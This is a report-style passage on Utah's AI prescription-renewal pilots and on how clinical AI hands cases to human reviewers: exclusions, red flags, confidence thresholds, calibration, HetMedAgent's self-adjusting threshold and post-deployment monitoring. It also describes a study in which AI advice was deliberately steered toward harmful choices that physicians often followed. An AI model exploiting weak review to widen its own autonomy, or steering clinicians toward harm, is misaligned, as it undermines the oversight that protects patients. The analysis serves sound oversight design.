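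The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician reviewed every refill. It adds that the board's role is advisory and that the board should have made its recommendation in a public meeting. In a statement to Axios for *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026), Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle also stressed that physicians review every prescription in the first phase.

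This was a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it did not address the board's main objection. Review of every refill is temporary, and the pilot is meant to test whether the state can do without it. At a board meeting in June, the physician assistant James Sutton complained that the discussion had begun with how to do this rather than whether to (Utah Medical Board (2026)). The AI office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

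Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, sided with the board and supported suspension. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to push for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

### What a pharmacy database leaves out

In its May memorandum, the AI office considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain the patient's health record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but it does not reliably show laboratory results, blood pressure, new diagnoses or a hospital note saying that a doctor stopped a drug. For the lisinopril patient, the missing information could include a blood test showing that her kidneys are failing.

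The office decided against a strict requirement. It cited an estimate that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and these patients may have the most to gain from the pilot. It also noted that pharmacists in Utah can already give an emergency refill without contacting the prescriber. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free telehealth visit, and that the company record why any patients decline both.

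The memorandum concedes that the comparison with pharmacists is imperfect. A pharmacist may know the patient, and up-to-date information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats. The memorandum's argument that a records requirement would add little safety is circular, because it relies partly on physicians reviewing every renewal in the first phase, and those physicians may lack the same records. The requirement would also matter most after their review ends.

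The office also claimed that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Its own proposals suggest otherwise:

- Flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, should come off the list.
- For the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the AI should ask about bleeding, neurological symptoms, new painkillers and planned procedures before each refill, and refer the patient after any "yes". Patients should also have current laboratory results on file and regular physician visits.
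- The AI should never renew a short course of a steroid such as prednisone by itself, and long-term users should see a physician at day 60 and every three months after that.
- Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, should have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and see a physician at day 90.

These rules are sensible, and they mostly work by bringing a clinician back into the process for the riskiest drugs. But they don't name ticagrelor, which is also on the list and prevents clots in much the same way as clopidogrel.

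Accounts differ on how many drugs the state removed. The slides for the medical board say one, HealthDay (2026) says two, and the Associated Press says several, including a drug for irregular heartbeats. One is most likely correct, at least up to August, when Fierce Healthcare reported that the list had 191 drugs, one fewer than in the agreement.

### The FDA stays out

Utah can waive its own licensing rules but not federal law, and the agreement makes Doctronic responsible for any federal permission it needs. The company's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought FDA permission. An FDA spokesperson said the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot but wanted to encourage innovation while keeping safety central. The Associated Press describes the FDA's approach as hands-off.

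The FDA's exemption for decision support would be hard to apply to prescription renewals that no clinician sees first. If the FDA does not act, a state AI office will make the main safety decisions. Its director, Zach Boyd, has said that Doctronic's AI has, if anything, been too cautious.

### Acne prescriptions and more refills

On October 5, 2026, the AI office announced three more health pilots, all described in Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Expect Fitness will use AI to write exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems, and the other two companies will prescribe drugs. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) also lists a pilot by the company Legion.

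August AI's pilot closely resembles Doctronic's. The software renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days for adults whose condition is stable, and cannot change the dose. It checks Surescripts and screens for interactions, gaps in treatment and suicidal thoughts. At first, physicians or other prescribers review refills in advance, and the company needs the state's written approval to reduce that review.

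Nolla Health's pilot goes further because the AI can issue a first prescription. Adults with mild or moderate acne photograph their faces from five angles and enter their medical history. The software scores the acne and chooses from eight creams, gels and other topical medicines. It then writes the prescription under a clinician's name.

Judged by the harm a mistake could do, a new acne cream may be a better candidate for autonomy than a routine refill of the blood thinner apixaban. With a refill, a clinician has already made the diagnosis and the patient has already taken the drug, but a mistake with a blood thinner can be fatal. With Nolla, the software may be wrong more often because a clinician has not necessarily diagnosed the acne, but the likeliest side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Boyd gave the comparatively low risk as a reason for choosing acne, according to KPCW's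 *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Review before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Review of a sample afterwards | 5% to 10% a month | At least 10% a month |
| Highest serious error rate compatible with a clean first phase | 1.2% | 3% |
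| The same after two clean phases | 0.24% | 0.6% |

Nolla's conditions for moving to the next phase are clearer than Doctronic's. Its AI's prescriptions must match the reviewers' decisions in at least 95% of cases, and the AI must miss no "hard stops", conditions that make a drug unsuitable and require immediate referral to a physician. Doctronic's AI would fail a 95% test on the first reviewer's verdict (91%) but pass on the more generous count (97%), so the state needs to decide in advance how to count matches.

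The second condition may be weaker than it sounds, because its value depends on how many patients have such a medical condition. If only five of the first 100 do, the AI could catch all five and still miss up to 45% of such patients in the long run. The reviewers could test this faster with invented patients who should not receive the drug.

Nolla met with the Medical Licensing Board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. The board's choice of physician addresses one weakness of the Doctronic results, which came from the company's own physicians. The University of Utah's health system and Intermountain Health have also signed agreements to test AI tools and report their findings. Hospitals hold laboratory results and clinical notes, so a refill pilot in a hospital might avoid the gaps in Surescripts data.

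### Has any pilot moved beyond prior review?

As of early November 2026, none of these companies is known to have moved beyond prior review. In July, the Associated Press reported that Doctronic expected to switch to fully automated refills soon. But Fierce Healthcare found the pilot still in its first phase seven months after launch, and in October the Hungarian news site Origo reported that a doctor still had to approve every renewal (*Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?*, 2026). Nolla began on October 5 with its first 100 patients, and on November 2 Holland & Knight described the later phases of the new pilots as still to come.

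The published results therefore come only from renewals that a physician checked first. Doctronic's agreement was due to end on October 24, 2026, a year after the last signature, but the state could extend it once, by up to 12 months.

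## Rules for deciding when the system must hand over to a person

Doctronic's AI referred 28% of renewal requests in Utah to a physician and recommended renewal for the rest. As long as a physician approves every renewal, she can correct cases the AI should have referred. Once the state cuts back that review, the referral rules become the main protection for most patients. This is true wherever software acts without a clinician approving each case.

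### Exclusions, red flags and confidence thresholds

A fixed exclusion keeps a category of cases away from the software. Doctronic's AI, for example, may not renew controlled substances or change a dose. Ordinary code can check a drug against a list, so an exclusion works even when the AI has misjudged the patient. However, it treats all patients in a category alike. Under a list of permitted drugs, the AI may handle a patient on lisinopril whose kidneys are failing, but not a stable patient whose drug isn't listed. The list can also have gaps, as when Utah's AI office proposed extra checks for clopidogrel but not for the similar drug ticagrelor.

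A red-flag rule hands over a case when a particular finding appears, such as bleeding in a patient on a blood thinner. It responds to the individual patient, regardless of how confident the AI is. But it misses findings that nobody asked about or recorded, and combinations of mild findings that are dangerous only together. The rule is also only as reliable as the software that detects the finding. In one scenario, ChatGPT's crisis banner disappeared when the prompt included laboratory values, although the patient was just as suicidal.

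Each new red flag also adds referrals. Utah's AI office wants the AI to ask patients on certain blood thinners about four things before each refill. If 5% of patients answered yes to each question, independently of the others, about 19% would need a clinician.

Under a confidence threshold, the system hands over a case when its estimated chance of being right falls below a set level. This can catch unusual cases that no committee thought to list, but it misses confident errors, such as the four wrong diagnoses that Decision2Care would have kept from reviewers. A single threshold also doesn't account for the harm an error could cause, since 95% confidence may be enough for an acne cream and far too low for a blood thinner. Some software cannot hand over uncertain cases at all. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that four widely cited medical models in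 use had no way to abstain.

Because these triggers fail in different circumstances, it makes sense to use them all and let any one of them stop the software. High confidence should never cancel a red flag. This approach produces more referrals, which can overload the reviewers.

*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes a way to limit reviewers' workload. Fixed clinical rules form the core of the system, and inexpensive language models screen cases against the patient's context. A stronger model then examines the ambiguous or risky cases, and a person sees only those that remain unresolved or carry high stakes. The proposal is conceptual, and its authors' affiliations include a company, healthPrecision. Each additional model can wrongly dismiss a case. If the screening models flag 95% of dangerous cases and the stronger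 model passes on 90% of those, the reviewer sees about 86% of the dangerous cases.

### When review is worth its cost

A confidence threshold sets how likely an error must be before a person checks the case. To calculate where to put it, let *p* be the probability that the software's output is wrong, *C*ₑ the cost of an error that reaches the patient, *C*ᵣ the cost of a review and *d* the share of errors that reviewers catch.

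- Without review, the average cost of a case is *pC*ₑ.
- With review, it is *C*ᵣ + (1 − *d*)*pC*ₑ, because the hospital pays for every review and for the errors that reviewers miss.

Review is worthwhile when the second amount is smaller, which means

*p* > *C*ᵣ / (*d* × *C*ₑ).

Suppose a review costs 1 unit and an error costs 200. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, a review is worthwhile when the probability of an error is above 0.625%. If they catch only 40%, the probability must be above 1.25%. The table applies these figures to 10,000 cases with an error probability of 1%.

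| | Errors that reach patients | Cost of reviews | Cost of errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Reviewers catch 80% | 20 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 14,000 |
| Reviewers catch 40% | 60 | 10,000 | 12,000 | 22,000 |

With the weaker reviewers, the calculation favours letting the software act alone. But the software still makes the same 100 errors, and without review all of them reach patients instead of 60. A hospital that dropped review for this reason might conclude that the AI no longer needed supervision, when the real problem was poor supervision. The formula compares only review with no review, but the hospital could also train its reviewers, give them more time, or stop using the software for that task.

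Estimates of *d* vary widely. Doctors in the AI Clinician simulation rejected 92% of the unsafe recommendations. Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a much worse result from a 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, in which 225 physicians read written cases about critically ill neurological patients alongside AI advice. Physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time when the researchers had deliberately steered the advice towards a harmful choice, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Counting every harmful choice avoided as a caught error gives a *d* of about 0.5. That may be too high, because only two of the 225 noticed the manipulation, but it may be too low for accidental mistakes, which may be easier to spot than advice designed to mislead.

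The catch rate also depends on the threshold. A stricter threshold sends more cases to the same staff, who then have less time for each one and probably miss more errors.

The formula also leaves out the harm that reviewers do when they change a correct output, as AMIE's reviewers sometimes did. Suppose that reviewers catch 80% of errors but also make 1% of correct outputs wrong. In the 10,000 cases above, they would fix 80 errors and introduce 99.

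### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

The rule compares *p* with a fixed threshold, so it needs calibrated probabilities. Suppose the software reports an error probability of 0.5% for a group of 10,000 patients, but the true figure is 2%. With reviewers who catch 80% of errors, the threshold is 0.625%, so the software hands none of these cases to a reviewer. Reviewing them would have cost 10,000 units and prevented 160 errors worth 32,000. According to LaRocco and colleagues, language models in particular tend to be overconfident.

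Checking calibration at such low error rates takes a lot of data. By the rule of three, a hospital would need about 480 cases with no errors to be reasonably sure that the true rate is below 0.625%. Those cases must all come from the patient group being checked, since a model can be well calibrated overall but overconfident for one group, such as patients with kidney disease.

The threshold should also depend on the action, because some errors cost more than others. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of errors. If an error with an acne cream costs 20 times as much as a review, review is worthwhile when *p* is above 6.25%. If an error with a blood thinner costs 2,000 times as much as a review, the threshold is 0.0625%.

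Under this rule, Decision2Care's threshold seems too lenient for many uses. The software was wrong in four of the 269 cases it kept, or 1.5%. With the same reviewers, keeping those cases makes sense only if preventing one error is worth fewer than about 84 reviews.

### HetMedAgent: a threshold that learns from reviewers

Some developers want the software to adjust its own threshold. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes HetMedAgent, which predicts whether heart patients will need hospital admission, why, and how severe their illness will be. One specialist model interprets ultrasound reports, another interprets heart tracings, and a general language model (GPT-4o in the main tests) combines their findings into a recommendation.

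HetMedAgent gives each case an uncertainty score made up of three equal parts: low confidence in the specialist models, disagreement between them, and a lack of continuity between the steps of the language model's reasoning. If the score exceeds a threshold θ, initially 0.5, the case goes to a clinician.

None of the score's three parts directly measures whether the recommendation is right. If the two specialist models agreed on a wrong reading and a coherent explanation followed, the score would be low. The confidence part uses only the more confident of the two models, so the less confident model has no effect on it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their confidence measure does not capture clinical correctness and that the score ignores severity.

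After each review, the software updates the threshold:

θ ← θ + 0.001(1 − 2*m*)

Here *m* is 1 if the clinician changed the decision and 0 if she accepted it. Each acceptance therefore raises the threshold by 0.001, which gives the software more autonomy, and each change lowers it by the same amount. If clinicians change a share *q* of the reviewed cases, the threshold moves by an average of 0.001(1 − 2*q*) per case, so autonomy grows on average whenever they change fewer than half. If they change 30 of 100, the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.54, and the system gains autonomy even though clinicians corrected nearly a third of its uncertain cases.

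The review-cost rule leads to a very different balance. If a review costs 1 and an uncorrected error costs 200, a review is worthwhile when it has more than a 1 in 200 chance of correcting an error. For the threshold to balance at that rate, each change a reviewer makes would have to lower the threshold 199 times as much as each acceptance raises it.

Automation bias makes the problem worse. If 60 of 100 reviewed recommendations are wrong, correcting all 60 lowers the threshold by 0.02, but correcting only 30 raises it by 0.04. The software then sends clinicians fewer cases, so they have fewer chances to discover its mistakes.

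As the threshold rises, the cases that still reach clinicians are the most uncertain ones and probably contain more errors. The share of recommendations that clinicians change may then climb to one half, which would stop the rise. But if clinicians correct fewer than half of the errors they see, and leave correct recommendations alone, the share can never reach one half. The threshold would keep rising on average even if every recommendation they reviewed was wrong.

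The published test could not show this because no clinician took part. Wang and colleagues ran 613 past cases through the system and used the recorded outcomes as feedback, which is equivalent to having a reviewer who catches every error. The fixed threshold sent 114 cases to review and the adjustable one sent 97.

They also report that the ratio of accuracy in the kept cases to accuracy in the escalated cases rose from 1.47 to 1.68. That ratio can rise just because the escalated cases become harder, so the increase does not show that the kept cases became safer. For future versions, they suggest adjusting the threshold for severity, limiting the size of updates and using the consensus of several clinicians. HetMedAgent's outputs remain recommendations even when no clinician reviews the case.

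### What prescribers say they would accept

LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 US clinicians who can prescribe. Three-quarters were physicians, and most of the rest were nurse practitioners. The researchers asked the clinicians about AI that issues prescriptions without a physician reviewing each one. A bill in Congress, H.R. 238, would make this possible by letting AI qualify as a prescriber.

Support for autonomous prescribing was low and depended on the drug and the patient. For refills of low-risk drugs, 23.5% of respondents supported it for patients without complex conditions and 14% for patients with them. For refills of high-risk drugs and for all new prescriptions, support was 5% or less. Most respondents came from a single university hospital system, and people with strong objections may have been more likely to answer, so support could be higher elsewhere.

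About two-thirds (67.4%) said they would not permit AI agents to prescribe without a mechanism that stops the agent when its confidence is low and sends the case to a clinician. Someone who opposes AI prescribing entirely could give the same answer, so this does not show that two-thirds would accept it with such a mechanism.

The respondents also rated the safety of two agents relative to one that never escalates, on a five-point scale from much worse to much better. An agent that escalated based on calibrated confidence averaged 3.71, while one that used uncalibrated confidence averaged 2.06, so the respondents considered unreliable escalation less safe than no escalation. This is reasonable if people are less vigilant because they expect the agent to ask for help. Otherwise, an agent that refers poorly chosen cases should do no worse than one that refers none.

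No single body received a majority of the choices for who should set the threshold. Regulators, independent clinical boards and similar bodies together received 59.5%, and AI companies received 5.3%.

LaRocco and colleagues also asked what a clinician should see when the system hands over a case. When the model was uncertain because medical evidence does not favour one treatment over another, 71% of respondents wanted a summary of the competing options. When it was uncertain because its training data included too few similar patients, only 37% wanted that summary, and 47% wanted the patient's data without a recommendation. Hiding the recommendation seems sensible when the model has little basis for it, since even a weak suggestion can influence the clinician, but the software must first be able to distinguish the two causes of uncertainty.

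When asked who was responsible for a serious drug reaction, respondents blamed institutions more than individuals. The gap was smallest when the AI had reported low confidence and the clinician had agreed with it anyway. Respondents blamed the clinician slightly less when the AI had reported high confidence. If courts and employers took the same view, clinicians would have a reason to defer to the AI when it reports high confidence, which is when they are least likely to notice that it is wrong.

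Evidence from actual use is scarce. LaRocco and colleagues know of only one published prospective trial of autonomous prescribing. In that trial, an algorithm prescribed a drug to prevent a serious complication of transplants, and physicians could veto the prescription.

### Why deployed agents stay tightly bounded

Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, interviewed 20 people in the US who develop, introduce or use AI in health care. The interviews took place between August and December 2025. Nearly all the interviewees said that current systems needed continuing human oversight, and one described them as "0% autonomous". They gave several reasons:

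- Surgeons and other clinicians remain responsible for the outcome, so they are slow to trust a tool that can be wrong.
- The systems can be inconsistent. When one professor's team repeatedly asked which clinical trials the same patient could join, the answer was sometimes four and sometimes none.
- Nobody has settled which measures matter, and public test data often leave out unusual patients.
- Clinical work crosses many departments. An agent that fills in the form for a wheelchair still leaves nurses, doctors and administrators to arrange the rest.

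These reasons fit the review-cost rule fairly well. One interviewee pointed out that an error rate might be tolerable in primary care, where a follow-up visit allows a correction, but not in an emergency department. Errors do less harm when they can be corrected. Another interviewee described software that helps clinicians program brain implants, cutting their time per patient from 15 minutes to five. The clinician still reviews the result, and a review this quick is worthwhile even when errors are uncommon.

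Mistakes in insurers' prior authorisation can affect patient safety, since they can delay a treatment or lead an insurer to refuse it. Another interviewee was more optimistic, saying that many start-ups concentrate on billing and prior authorisation because these generally don't affect safety.

The 20 interviews by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues are not enough to support their conclusion that fully autonomous AI does not exist in clinical care. UpDoc appears to adjust insulin doses within preset limits, and LaRocco and colleagues cite work on health systems that have adopted autonomous AI testing for diabetic eye disease. But both do a narrow task, which is consistent with the broader finding that hospitals tightly limit what these systems can do.

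### Scope of practice and the autonomy safety case

Liu and Liu propose two records to define those bounds. An automation scope of practice states what the software may do and under which conditions, much as a nurse's scope of practice defines which treatments the nurse may give. An autonomy safety case links that permission to evidence from the place where the software will work, and states the remaining risks.

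The scope of practice might allow the software to order one repeat lactate test for the ward patient after four hours, provided that the laboratory connection works and a nurse can cancel the order. The safety case would need evidence from that hospital that the software orders the test for the right patients and that nurses cancel wrong orders in time. Results from elsewhere would not be enough, because the Epic Sepsis Model's performance varied so much between hospitals. The remaining risks might include needless blood draws and results that nobody reads.

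Liu and Liu say the hospital should withhold, downgrade or suspend the action when a condition that supports the permission fails. The examples in this table are hypothetical.

| What goes wrong | Response |
|---|---|
| One patient's earlier lactate result is missing | Withhold: the software does not place the order and alerts the ward doctor |
| No nurse is free to watch the orders tonight | Downgrade: the software prepares each order, but a doctor must sign it |
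| An update changes which patients get the test | Suspend: the software stops ordering until the hospital has tested the update |

Downgrading helps only if the doctor has time to review the orders. A ward with too few nurses may also have too few doctors, in which case suspension is safer. The hospital should therefore decide in advance who takes over the work and how much of it they can manage. Liu and Liu say their proposals still need independent evaluation for feasibility, workload and effects on care.

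### Monitoring after deployment

A hospital can respond to a failed condition only if somebody notices it. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* describes the risk of silent failure, in which software seems to work normally but becomes less clinically useful. It recommends minimum standards for detecting this decline, separate results for different patient groups, and a planned response when performance deteriorates.

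It is unclear how often hospitals do this. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments, none of which reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight. The paper does not name or link to the review, so the finding should count as unverified. Even if it is accurate, some hospitals may have had mechanisms that the studies did not report. The finding may also be consistent with the interviews, because clinicians can check every output without anyone tracking how the system performs over time.

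A similar gap appears in *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps Into a Deployment-Derived AI Readiness Preimplementation Checklist*, a better-documented study that looked back at two AI deployments in Britain's National Health Service. At launch, plans for monitoring and rules for stopping the software were less complete than the arrangements for data protection and purchasing. Escalation routes were also unclear when a clinician disagreed with the AI. But two deployments cannot show how common these problems are, and the study did not test whether different assessors would give the same ratings.

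Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, recommend measuring missed and late escalations, the work left for staff, and whether reviewers find errors in time to correct them. Depending on the results, the hospital might revise the escalation rules, limit the software to a narrower task, or suspend or retire it.

Missed escalations are among the cases the software kept, so the hospital has to sample those as well. Suppose the software handles 10,000 cases and hands over 2,000, of which 320 needed a clinician. Reviewers check a random 400 of the other 8,000 and find four that it should have handed over. That suggests it missed about 80 cases among the 8,000, so about 400 cases needed a clinician and the software handed over 320 of them, or about 80%. This estimate is rough because the sample contained only four missed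 cases.

The reviewers' judgements need checking too. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study of AI that extracted hospital quality measures from records, in which human error caused nearly half of the disagreements between the AI and the staff. If the hospital treats every disagreement as a software error, it may restrict a system that makes fewer mistakes than its reviewers.

An alert can also appear to become less accurate because staff act on it. Suppose that 40% of the patients flagged by a deterioration model would go to intensive care without extra treatment, and that the alert lets staff prevent half of those admissions. The model's positive predictive value, measured as the share of flagged patients who go to intensive care, falls from 40% to 20%, although the model is as accurate as before. A rule that suspended the software whenever this value fell below 30% would switch off a useful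 alert. To distinguish this effect from a real decline, the hospital could, where ethical, keep the alert silent for a randomly chosen group of patients and compare their predictions and outcomes with those of the other patients.
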